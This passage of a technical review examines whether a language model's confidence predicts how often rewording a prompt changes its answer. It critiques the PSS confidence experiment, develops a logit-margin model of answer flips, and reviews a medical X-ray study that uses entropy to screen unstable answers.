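| Difference between the two Llama3 models | 0.167 | 0.275 |

On Arena Hard Auto, rewording a prompt changed a response's score almost as much as switching between an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of that change may be noise from the GPT-4 judge, since the study never had it score equally good responses to the same prompt for comparison.

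Zhuo and colleagues also grouped the Arena Hard prompts into 20 categories. They conclude that models are more robust on tasks that rely on knowledge and more sensitive on those that involve coding or creativity. However, sensitivity ranged only from 0.225 for business solutions to 0.283 for coding and data visualisation, and another coding category, "multilingual programming and debugging", was among the five least sensitive.

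These rewritten requests are the study's only real paraphrases, and Zhuo and colleagues did not measure confidence on them.

### The confidence experiment

For the confidence experiment, Zhuo and colleagues returned to CommonsenseQA and its 12 templates. They used three models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, InternLM2-7B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat. For each template $p$ in the set $P$, they took the probability of the model's most likely next token, and they averaged these probabilities to get the item's confidence:

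$$C=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\max_t P(t\mid p)$$

They then sorted the items into four intervals by PSS and plotted the average confidence in each. With 12 templates, PSS can take only seven values, so each interval corresponds to an exact number of variants in the minority.

| PSS interval | Variants in the minority | Mistral-7B | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
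| 0.15–0.30 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.30–0.45 | 2 or 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.45–0.60 | 4 to 6 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

All three models were most confident on the items whose correctness never changed across prompt variants. InternLM2-20B's average confidence was 0.88 on those items and 0.60 on items where a single variant's result differed from the rest. For Mistral-7B, the difference was only five points.

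Zhuo and colleagues describe confidence as decreasing when the model is sensitive, but most of the decrease is between items that never change and items with one variant in the minority. From there to items split almost evenly, confidence falls by another seven points for InternLM2-20B and two for Mistral-7B, but rises by two for InternLM2-7B. Confidence is therefore much better at indicating whether an item changes at all than how sensitive it is.

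The lowest interval contains only questions that the model got right under every template or wrong under every template. If a model gets most of the questions right, the comparison is largely between questions it always answers correctly and questions it sometimes gets wrong. Any model whose confidence tracks its accuracy would be more confident on the first group.

### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

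Here is a simple imaginary model in which confidence has no influence on robustness. Its answer to each variant is right or wrong by an independent random draw, with a 95% chance of being right on easy items and a 60% chance on hard ones. Its confidence is well calibrated, so it averages 0.95 on easy items and 0.60 on hard ones. The expected PSS is the chance that two draws differ, $2a(1-a)$, with $a$ now standing for the chance of being right:

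| | Confidence | Expected PSS |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 0.95 | 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 |
| Hard items | 0.60 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.48 |

For this model, confidence would fall as PSS rises, much as it does in the paper's chart, but only because difficulty affects both.

The usual remedy is to compare items of equal difficulty. Accuracy on the same 12 variants can't serve as the measure of difficulty, because it determines PSS exactly. Every item with nine correct answers out of 12 has a PSS of 0.41, so confidence can't explain any differences in PSS among them. Researchers would need another measure of difficulty, such as how many other models answer the question correctly. They could also count changes of answer instead of changes in correctness, but Zhuo and colleagues did neither.

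The chart might also understate the link between confidence and stable answers because of how PSS treats wrong answers. If the model is unsure of an item and gives several different wrong answers, its confidence is low and its answer is unstable, as the claim predicts, but the item's PSS is 0. Such items lower the average confidence of the most robust group.

### Averages over the same twelve prompts

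The experiment uses the same 12 prompts to measure confidence and sensitivity. It therefore doesn't test whether confidence on known wordings predicts flips on new ones. Averaging confidence over 12 templates also removes much of the noise in a single reading, an advantage that an ordinary user doesn't have. Xia and colleagues found a typical variation of five points across instructions, which is as large as the drop in Mistral-7B's confidence from stable items to items with one variant in the minority.

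Zhuo and colleagues report only the average for each group. They give no correlation coefficient, no measure of spread and no count of the items in each interval, so the chart can't show how well confidence would identify an individual sensitive item. If confidence followed a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, and their averages differed by $d$, the AUROC would be

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

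where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Mistral-7B's five-point difference, a standard deviation of five points would give an AUROC of 0.76, and one of 15 points would give 0.59, not much better than guessing. InternLM2-20B's difference of 28 points would give 0.91 even with a standard deviation of 15. Real confidence scores crowd towards 1 and don't follow a bell curve, so these are only rough illustrations, but the same bars are compatible with a useful signal or a nearly useless one.

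The evidence is also narrow. The three models come from two families and have 7 to 20 billion parameters. The experiment covers only template changes on one of the paper's four datasets.

### What the first token measures

Four of the CommonsenseQA templates end with "Answer:" and three ask for a letter. The other five do neither, so a chat model may reply with a sentence. The paper's appendix has examples from ARC-Challenge, which uses the same templates but with four options. In one, the question asks which purpose a physical model would serve least well, and InternLM2-7B-Chat began its reply "A physical model would be least helpful" before choosing option D. If the confidence score comes from the first token of such a reply, it reflects how certain the model was about starting the sentence with the word "A". Someone looking only at that token could mistake it for a choice of option A.

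Zhuo and colleagues don't specify whether they divided each probability by the total for the five option letters. InternLM2-7B's low figures suggest they didn't. If the probabilities covered only five options, the highest could never be below 0.20, so an average of 0.22 would mean the model was almost evenly divided between the five on nearly every template. It's hard to see how such a model could be consistently right, or consistently wrong, on 11 templates out of 12. More likely, much of the probability went to words that begin a sentence rather than to the option letters.

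This could produce part of the correlation by itself. Suppose a model tends to answer certain questions in prose. Its first token may have a low probability because a sentence can begin in many ways, and an automatic grader may fail to find the chosen option in some of the replies. The item would then have low confidence and a high PSS because of the reply's format. The paper doesn't show that this happened, but the experiment has no check that would rule it out.

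### The correct answer or the top answer

In the introduction, Zhuo and colleagues write that they used the confidence "associated with the correct answer", but their formula and the text around it use the probability of the most likely token. The two probabilities are the same when the model is right and can be very different when it is wrong. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ and 10³⁰, Model 2 gave its top answer probabilities of 56% and 68% under the two wordings, averaging 62%. It gave the correct answer, A, probabilities of 56% and 25%, averaging about 41%.

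The choice changes the relationship one would expect to see. Here are three invented items with 12 variants each.

| Item | PSS | Average probability of the top answer | Average probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Right half the time | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Always the same wrong answer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Confidence measured as the top answer's probability is high for the two stable items and low for the unstable one. If it is measured as the correct answer's probability instead, PSS is 0 when confidence is very low, highest in the middle, and 0 again when confidence is very high. A chart of group averages would hide this hump because it combines the two ends. The stable items here average 0.475 and the unstable item is at 0.50, so confidence would appear almost unrelated to robustness, even though one answer is clearly the most probable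 for each stable item.

The experiment most likely used the top token's probability, because the formula is the more precise statement. That is also the sensible choice, since a model can be confident in a wrong answer and keep giving it. If the experiment used the correct answer's probability instead, the bars would mostly show how often the model answered each group of items correctly. On a dataset where the model rarely gets an item wrong on every template, the two versions would look similar, so the chart alone isn't enough to tell which one was used.

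### From a correlation to an explanation

Zhuo and colleagues state the link between confidence and robustness more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that higher confidence "correlates with increased prompt robustness". In their list of contributions, they call prompt sensitivity "fundamentally an outward appearance" of the model's confidence. After presenting the chart, they call it "an external manifestation of the model's decoding logic", which is vaguer, since any change in the output reflects how the model computes it. Their limitations section mentions the cost of testing more examples and prompt variants, but not the confidence experiment.

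The experiment supports only the abstract's version of the claim, and only for three models, one dataset and one set of templates. Zhuo and colleagues never altered a model's confidence to see whether its sensitivity changed. They found that adding worked examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, but didn't measure confidence in that experiment.

The results across models don't support the stronger claim either. InternLM2-7B had less than half the confidence of InternLM2-20B in every interval, yet it was one of the most robust models on average across the four datasets. This doesn't refute the claim, because raw confidence isn't comparable between models.

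### How later papers have used the study

Later researchers have adopted the study's metric and templates more readily than its explanation. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* repeats the finding as a correlation. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* credits the study with relating PSS to confidence, but places it among work that measures sensitivity without offering a way to reduce it. It also finds no work in the literature it covers that connects prompt sensitivity to selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. Sadanandan and Behzadan, among others, have since tested more directly whether confidence predicts flips.

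Liu and Chu argue that existing sensitivity metrics contribute little to understanding why models are sensitive. They propose instead an upper bound on how much a change of template can alter the log probability of the correct answer. The bound is larger when the new template moves the model's internal state further and when the log probability is more sensitive to such movements. They compared this bound with PSS using all 12 templates. Within each family of models, a higher average bound was associated with a higher PSS.

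This comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the confidence experiment. It covers 11 models in four families, so each trend line has only two or three points, and the Llama3.2 line fits perfectly because it has only two. Liu and Chu also take the correlation as evidence that the bound influences sensitivity, although they have separate evidence from an experiment that altered the models' internal states. They didn't test confidence as a competing explanation, but their account does include how far a rewording moves the model, which the 2024 study left out.

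*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* proposes a different root cause of prompt sensitivity, which is instability in how a model combines the words of a prompt. It finds that small edits can greatly change these interactions between words even when the final output stays the same. In tests of 50 open models, fine-tuning, larger scale and worked examples reduced sensitivity by stabilising the simpler interactions, which involve only a few words. Confidence could still play a role, because a model that strongly favours one answer might keep it despite a large internal change, but it would then be only part of the explanation.

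Even the name PSS no longer refers to a single measure. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) uses the abbreviation for a "Prompt Sensitivity Score", which compares a model's output under a particular prompt with its output under a baseline prompt:

$$\text{PSS}(m,c)=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{o}_c-\mathbf{o}_{\text{baseline}}\rVert_2}{\sigma_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model, $\mathbf{o}_c$ and $\mathbf{o}_{\text{baseline}}$ are the two outputs represented as lists of numbers, and $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's outputs vary anyway. The paper credits the original metric with the idea of a baseline, but Zhuo and colleagues compare every pair of variants and treat none of them as the baseline. The new score is also meant for deliberate interventions, such as assigning the model a persona or trying to get around its safety training. These can change what the prompt asks for.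 The new score doesn't depend on correctness, so the link between PSS and accuracy no longer follows from the formula, and neither does the 2024 result about confidence.

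## Why a confident answer should be harder to change

When a model is confident, its top answer has a large lead over the runner-up, and a rewording has to erase that lead to change the answer. This is a reason to expect the pattern that Zhuo and colleagues found. How well the lead protects the answer depends on how far the rewording moves the logits, which a confidence score from a single prompt doesn't measure.

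### Margin and displacement

With two possible answers, A and B, the model's choice depends only on the logit difference $d=z_A-z_B$. It answers A when $d$ is positive and B when $d$ is negative, and the size of $d$ is the logit margin $m$. A rewording changes $d$ by some amount $\delta$, its displacement of the logit difference. If the model answered A to the original wording, so that $d=m$, it flips to B exactly when

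$$m+\delta<0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta<-m$$

In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ and 10³⁰, the rewording lowered A's logit by 0.8 and raised B's by 0.6, so $\delta$ was −1.4 for both imaginary models. In Model 1, A's lead over B shrank from 3.0 to 1.6, so the model still answered A. In Model 2, A's lead was only 0.4, so the logit difference fell to −1.0 and the answer changed to B. A shift of +1.4 would have changed neither model's answer.

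With more than two options, the model's answer flips if any lower-ranked answer gains more on the top answer than the gap between them. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, use this condition to explain why a model can give different outputs for the same prompt when the computer stores its numbers in a different 16-bit format. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared models with compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely or leave some out to save memory. Under fairly mild compression, a median of 87% of the flips were swaps between the top two tokens, so the margin between those two accounts for most flips in that setting.

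In the rounding experiment, where displacement is tiny, Du and colleagues gave a small model, TinyLlama, 100 school mathematics problems. Its output differed between the two formats on 59 of them. The median margin where the outputs first differed was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties. At comparable points in outputs that agreed, the median margin was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated inside the network didn't distinguish these outputs from the ones that differed.

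Rewording a prompt moves the logits much further than rounding error does. Du and colleagues put the typical rounding error in a logit at about 0.026. Liu and Chu found that the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed by 2.49 on average between two wordings of an ARC-Challenge prompt, which is a twelvefold change in probability. A shift that large can change the model's answer even when its top choice is well ahead of the next.

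### The chance of a flip

Nobody knows $\delta$ before trying the rewording, so we can treat it as random. If it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the chance of a flip is

$$P(\text{flip})=P(\delta<-m)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

Felicio derives the same formula by adding independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each logit. The two noise variances add, so $s=\sigma\sqrt2$.

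With two options, a token confidence of $c$ corresponds to a margin of $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The table below illustrates the formula with two arbitrary values of $s$, which aren't estimates for a real model.

| Token confidence | Logit margin | Flip chance if $s=1$ | Flip chance if $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 34% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.4% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | under 0.001% | 1.1% |

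The chance that an answer flips falls steeply as the model's confidence rises, but it also depends heavily on $s$. Doubling $s$ makes an answer given with 90% confidence about ten times as likely to flip.

These chances are for one rewording. If someone tries 11 more wordings with independent shifts and $s=2$, the chance that at least one of them changes the answer is about 80% for the item with 0.90 confidence and 11% for the item with 0.99. Shifts from similar wordings are probably not independent, which would lower these figures, but a fairly confident answer can still change when many wordings are tried.

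The formula also helps to explain why a model's average confidence may be a poor guide to its overall flip rate. When shifts are small, only items close to a tie can flip. Felicio gives the approximation

$$\text{flip rate}\approx\tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\delta|$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of items with margins near zero and $\mathbb{E}|\delta|$ is the average size of the shift. The factor of one half is there because only shifts towards the rival answer can cause a flip. Suppose that near zero there are 10% of items per unit of margin, and that the average shift is 0.4. The flip rate is then about 2%, whether the remaining items have margins of 3 or 30. For compressed models, the measured flip rate was typically between 0.93 and 1.09 times this prediction, depending on the type of text. The approximation may not hold for rewordings, whose shifts are much larger.

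### When the size of the shift varies

Confidence ranks items by stability only if $s$ doesn't vary much with confidence. An answer with 0.99 confidence and $s=3$ has a 6% chance of flipping, while one with 0.90 confidence and $s=1$ has only a 1.4% chance. If $s$ were always half the margin, every item would have the same 2.3% chance of flipping, and confidence wouldn't predict stability at all.

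A model might instead have both larger margins and smaller shifts on questions about familiar facts. Confidence would then predict flips very well and look more useful than it does in the table, but part of the stability would come from the smaller shifts.

What counts is the ratio $m/s$. This is why doubling all of a model's logits raises its confidence without making it any more stable, since it doubles both $m$ and $s$. Research on neural networks with guaranteed robustness uses a similar ratio. In *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of that work, the distance that an input can move without changing the network's decision is at least

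$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt2}$$

where $M$ is the margin and $L$ is a cap on how fast the network's outputs can change as the input moves. An ordinary network may have a much larger margin than one designed for robustness and still lose it over a much shorter distance. Rewording a question isn't a small step through a continuous space, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly, but a large margin is just as hard to interpret without knowing how much a rewording can move it.

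Real shifts don't always average zero either. Under compression they nearly do: Felicio found that, among tokens with small margins, a median of 50.4% of shifts went towards the rival. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt has a very different effect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested this on models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They defined the margin as the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it is negative when the model answers "no". The margins with and without the extra text roughly followed a straight line:

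$$m_{\text{new}}\approx a\,m_{\text{old}}+b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a test of whether objects appear in an image, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05. A "yes" with 80% confidence has a margin of 1.39, which becomes −0.29, so the answer changes to "no", whereas a "no" with 80% confidence goes from −1.39 to −1.81, so the model becomes more confident in the same answer. According to the fitted line, a "yes" stayed the same only above about 87% confidence, while a "no" never changed. Two equally confident answers can therefore differ greatly in how easily they change, depending on which answer the added text makes more likely.

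Wang and colleagues suggest a reason for the line. A model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in its prompt, so irrelevant text takes some of it from the image and the question. The new margin is then a mixture of the original margin and any preference the added text produces. They present this as a partial account, not a full causal explanation.

In their data, larger margins also shifted more, which violates another of the formula's assumptions. On the same fitted line, a margin of 2 falls by about 1.95 and a margin of 6 falls by 3.75. The second answer survives because it loses a smaller share of its lead. Flip rates generally fell as the original margin grew, so the simple formula can be wrong in its details but right that weaker preferences are easier to overturn. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varied the instructions given to a model that judges other models' responses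 and similarly found that verdicts changed most often where a separate run had shown only a weak preference.

Adding irrelevant text differs from rewording a prompt, but a prompt template can also add words unrelated to the question, such as an opening sentence about a helpful assistant. When Wang and colleagues added a short statement that the irrelevant text might be related to the image, the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers that changed on MME, a broad set of image questions, rose from 4.3% to 42.0%.

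### Confidence under one wording doesn't fix the answer under another

Top-token confidence and stability aren't linked by definition. The probabilities for one prompt don't limit the logits for another, so a model could answer A with probability 0.99 under one wording and B with probability 0.99 under the next. Averaging the top token's probability over several wordings, as Zhuo and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because the average would still be 0.99 if the answer alternated.

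If confidence instead meant the average probability of one particular answer A, such as the correct one, part of its link with stability would follow from arithmetic alone. Whenever A is not the top answer, its probability is at most 0.5. If its average probability over all wordings is 0.99, another answer can therefore come out on top in at most 2% of them, which means none of 12 templates. An average of 0.90 would allow at most two of the 12.

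Very confident answers sometimes flip in practice. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example with two questions about fluid around the lungs. For "Is there pleural effusion?", the model favoured "yes" by a margin of 8.75, which is more than 99.9% confidence if "yes" and "no" are the only options. For "Is pleural fluid present?", it favoured "no" by 0.625. With $s=2$, the formula predicts that an answer with a margin of 8.75 has only about a six in a million chance of flipping.

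The example comes from an analysis of answers that flipped, so it can't show how often this happens. It does suggest that a single normal distribution underestimates the largest shifts, at least for some models. Confidence can still be informative. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that entropy from a single prompt predicted flips on related medical questions with an AUROC of 0.823.

### Why confident probabilities barely move

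A high probability also tends to stay high for a reason that has little to do with the answer. Softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 1, an effect known as saturation. With two options,

$$p_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_A}{\partial d}=1-p_A$$

The second formula gives the rate at which A's log probability changes with the logit difference. This rate is 0.4 when A has a probability of 0.60 and only 0.01 when A has a probability of 0.99. The table shows A's probability after the logit difference falls by 1 or by 5.

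| Original probability of A | After a fall of 1 | After a fall of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

A fall of 1 lowers the probability in the last row by only two percentage points, but it reduces A's lead by as much as in the other rows. A fall of 5 changes the answer in all three rows.

The same factor appears when the hidden state moves. A linear output layer gives each token $i$ a list of weights $w_i$ and computes its logit as $z_i=w_i\cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a study of how training on human preferences changes a model's probabilities, gives the gradient of a token's log probability:

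$$\nabla_h\ln p_A=w_A-\sum_i p_i w_i$$

The gradient indicates which direction of movement raises the log probability fastest, and its length is the rate. With two options, the probabilities add up to 1, so the formula becomes

$$\nabla_h\ln p_A=(1-p_A)(w_A-w_B)$$

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to the final hidden state is $w_A-w_B$, without the factor $1-p_A$. A given movement of the hidden state therefore shifts the logit difference by the same amount whether or not the model is confident. Saturation makes the probability less sensitive to such movements, but a confident answer is harder to change because its logit difference is larger to begin with.

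This affects how researchers should measure sensitivity. A study that records changes in probability will find that confident items are steadier, even if rewording moves the logits equally on every item. Probabilities can also hide large differences between confident items. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires raising its logit by 9.22, but changes its log probability by only 0.01. If rewording shifted logits with a standard deviation of 4, the chance of the answer flipping would be about 13% for an item at 99% and 0.03% for one at 99.9999%.

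With two options, probabilities and margins rank items in the same order, but their averages can rank groups of items differently, and rounding probabilities can make items with very different margins look the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that alter a model's internal states, warns that probabilities saturate and describes the logit difference as a good measure.

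### Liu and Chu's bound

Liu and Chu develop a more general account of displacement. They treat the log probability of a chosen token $y$ as a function of the hidden state, with $h_0$ for the original prompt and $h_1$ for the reworded one. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a curved function near a point by a flat one with the same slope. Applied here, it gives

$$\ln p(y\mid h_1)-\ln p(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\ln p(y\mid h_0)\cdot\Delta h,\qquad \Delta h=h_1-h_0$$

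The dot product of two vectors can't be larger than the product of their lengths, a rule called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Liu and Chu use it to obtain an upper bound:

$$|\Delta\ln p(y\mid h)|\le\lVert\nabla_h\ln p(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

The first factor is how quickly the log probability can change as the hidden state moves, and the second is how far the rewording moves it. If either factor is close to zero, the token must have nearly the same probability under both wordings. If both are large, a big change is possible but not certain, because the hidden state may move in a direction that hardly affects the token's probability.

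The bound can be very loose. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, a random movement is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and would change the log probability by an average of only about one seventieth of the bound. This only indicates how much the direction matters, because rewordings don't move the hidden state at random.

The bound already depends on confidence. At the output layer with two options, its first factor equals $(1-p)\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. For the same displacement, the bound is 40 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.60$. This reduction reflects saturation, not the margin. Liu and Chu normally use the correct answer as the chosen token. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, $p$ is therefore near zero and the bound is loose, even though the model may be very unlikely to change its answer.

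They measured both factors in their 11 models, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama3.2 families. They combined Zhuo and colleagues' 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, and also used 500 open-ended instructions. In Llama3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the displacement between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose with depth, as it did in all the other models.

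Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet-101, an image classifier they trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. Pictures of the same class moved closer together as they passed through the first three of the network's four stages. In the third stage, versions of the network with tighter clusters classified more accurately. Liu and Chu conclude that language models instead spread out prompts that mean the same thing, and that this is why rewording can change their outputs.

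### Do language models spread equivalent prompts apart?

The two measurements are not directly comparable. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so the distances reflected only direction. For the language models, they used the plain difference between hidden states, which also grows when the hidden states get longer.

Hidden states get longer as they pass through a transformer. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude as common between the input and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured smaller increases over the layers it analysed, by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 10 degrees are 1.7 apart. If both grow to length 44 at the same angle, they are 7.7 apart. Some of the growth in displacement could therefore come from the vectors getting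 longer, not from a larger difference in their directions.

The near-zero starting displacement may not mean much either. If Liu and Chu compared prompts at the last position, where the model predicts the answer, two templates ending in "Answer:" would start with the same token there, and their displacement could only grow as later layers added information from the rest of the prompt. Even a model that processed both prompts correctly would show some of this growth.

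It is also unclear what a bound that rises with depth implies. Each layer gives a separate bound on the same final difference in log probability. If all these bounds were valid, the smallest, from the early layers, would be the most informative. But an early hidden state at one position doesn't determine the output, because later layers can still use information from other positions. The Taylor approximation also becomes less reliable as displacement grows. Liu and Chu justify it by saying that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the model moves them far apart. They acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors.

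One of their checks shows that a higher bound needn't mean a larger change. They repeated the analysis, replacing the correct answer first with a random wrong option and then with a random digit. The bound was higher for digits than for answer options, yet the log probabilities of digits changed much less when the template changed.

Within each model family, a higher average bound went with a higher PSS, but this comparison doesn't separate the gradient from the displacement, so either could explain the trend. Liu and Chu test displacement more directly by removing it at a chosen layer.

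Displacement also depends on the kind of rewording. Moving an instruction from the end of the template to the beginning shifted the hidden state more than adding a word such as "carefully" near the end. Liu and Chu report in their main text that replacing a word with a synonym causes less displacement than these edits, but in their appendix they report that it causes more in every model. If one kind of rewording simply moves every item further, the flip rate rises, but confidence can still rank the items correctly.

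Their finding that templates usually account for more of the variation in logits than questions do raises a harder problem for confidence. A template may favour one option over another, whatever the question. We can write the shift in the logit difference for item $i$ under template $j$ as

$$\delta_{ij}=b_j+e_{ij}$$

where $b_j$ is the template's effect on every item and $e_{ij}$ is what remains for this particular item. If $b_j$ is −1 and the remainder is small, nearly every A answer with a margin below 1 flips to B, while the B answers stay the same. Confidence alone can't distinguish a vulnerable A from a safe B with the same margin. Liu and Chu analysed the logit of a single token, not the difference between two, so their results don't show how large $b_j$ is. The balance could also be different in models larger than the small ones they tested.

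## How well confidence predicts which answers change

In theory, rewording a prompt is less likely to change an answer whose probability is well above the alternatives. But a rewording may shift the probabilities much more on some questions than on others, so we have to measure how often a confidence score identifies the answers that change.

A user who asks a question once has one confidence score and wants to know whether a different wording would have changed the answer. A fair test should therefore take the score from one wording, count how often the answer changes on other wordings that weren't used to compute the score, and check the prediction for each item. Zhuo and colleagues' experiment did not meet any of these three conditions.

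### Reading an AUROC

The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC. To calculate it for flips, pair every flipping item with every stable item and find the share of pairs in which the flipping item has the lower confidence. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_F\,n_S}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in S}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i<c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of $n_F$ flipping items, $S$ is the set of $n_S$ stable ones, and $c$ is the confidence score. Suppose two flipping items have confidences of 0.55 and 0.90, and three stable items have 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. The flipping item has the lower confidence in five of the six pairs, all except 0.90 and 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

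An AUROC is hard to interpret without the flip rate. Imagine a confidence threshold that catches 60% of the flipping items and wrongly flags 15% of the stable ones. Those two percentages can stay the same whether flips are rare or common, but the value of a warning can't:

| Items that flip | Flagged items that really flip |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 80% |

If only 2% of items flip, about 12 of every 13 warnings are false alarms.

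### Chest X-ray questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a test of this kind on MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images. Each question asks whether an X-ray shows some condition, and the model answers yes or no. They used a version trained further for accuracy and consistency, which had cut the share of questions whose answers flipped from 74% to 13%. They measured confidence as the entropy of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a single run per question.

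The main test set has 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, with about five paraphrases each. A question counted as flipping if any paraphrase changed the answer, whether or not the original answer was right, and 114 questions (13.2%) flipped. Entropy predicted which questions flipped with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% confidence interval 0.778 to 0.864). This means that in roughly 15,000 of the 85,000 or so possible pairs of one flipping and one stable question, the stable question had the higher entropy. Flipping questions had 0.17 nats more entropy than stable ones, where the maximum is 0.69.

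Some rewrites change the question, so a changed answer can be correct. To exclude these cases, Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test twice, first without rewrites that alter what the question asks for, and then also without rewrites that reverse yes and no.

| Rewrites included | Number of rewrites | Flipping items | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 |
| Same kind of question | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 |
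| Same kind of question, no reversals | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 |

The stricter definitions removed a fifth of the rewrites but only ten of the items whose answers changed, so doubtful paraphrases can't explain much of the result. However, fixed rules determined the rewrites' labels, and a clinician had individually reviewed a rewrite for only 28 of the 861 items. GPT-5-mini wrote the paraphrases, and people may reword questions in ways that shift the tested model's logits further.

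The result held up when Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test. Five versions of the model, trained from different random starting points, had an average AUROC of 0.828 with a standard deviation of 0.021. On 196 questions from MIMIC-CXR, an American collection, the AUROC was 0.821, although some of those images had appeared in the model's training data. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA-RAD-7B, which has a different architecture, had an AUROC of 0.83 on 732 of the PadChest questions and 0.905 on 167 from MIMIC-CXR.

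These numbers are for predicting whether any of about five paraphrases changes the answer. The AUROC for a single paraphrase could be higher or lower. An AUROC of 0.82 doesn't imply that the chance of a change rises steadily with entropy, and Sadanandan and Behzadan don't claim that it does.

### A misleading 0.95

LLaVA-RAD without fine-tuning had the highest AUROC on PadChest (0.95), but it was one of the least useful models and answered "yes" to 89.6% of the questions. A model this biased toward one answer rarely changes it, because a rewording seldom shifts the logits far enough to produce a "no". The few answers that do change are closest to the decision boundary, so they are easy to identify by their entropy.

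Suppose a model answers "yes" to 990 of 1,000 questions with a large margin whatever the X-ray shows, and its other ten answers are near-ties that flip when the question is reworded. Its margin predicts the flips perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, yet a doctor learns almost nothing from the model's answers or from their stability. For this reason, Sadanandan and Behzadan treat the fine-tuned model's AUROC of 0.83 as the real replication, and they advise reading any flip AUROC alongside accuracy and the flip rate.

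### Confidence as a screen

A clinic could let the model answer only when entropy is below a threshold and send the other cases to a person. When Sadanandan and Behzadan kept the 80% of PadChest answers with the lowest entropy, the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%. The initial 12.1% matches the strictest definition of a flip, under which 104 items change.

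The model would answer about 689 questions and withhold 172 answers. About 65 of the withheld answers (38%) would be unstable, compared with 5.7% of the answers it gives. A perfect ranking would have put all 104 unstable answers among the 172 withheld, but this one leaves about 39 of them among the confident answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan write in their abstract that a single run of the model "flags" the items on which it contradicts itself. At this threshold, it flags about five in eight of those items, and about 120 of the 172 answers it withholds are correct.

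A stricter threshold removes more of the unstable answers but leaves far more questions unanswered. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose a threshold on a random half of the questions and applied it to the other half, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. On average, 0.6% of the remaining answers were wrong and 1.6% flipped, but the model answered only 21% of the questions. They regard this as the limit of the trade-off, not a practical setting.

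More computation didn't improve the screen for errors on PadChest. Ten runs with small random changes to the model ranked right and wrong answers no better than one run did. Averaging five separately trained versions did worse on PadChest but was the best method tested on MIMIC-CXR. These comparisons covered only errors, so it remains unclear whether extra runs would help predict which answers change when a question is reworded. Rescaling the probabilities on held-out questions reduced the expected calibration error from 11.1% to 3.6%, which makes a threshold easier to interpret but doesn't change the ranking. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend choosing the threshold again at every hospital.

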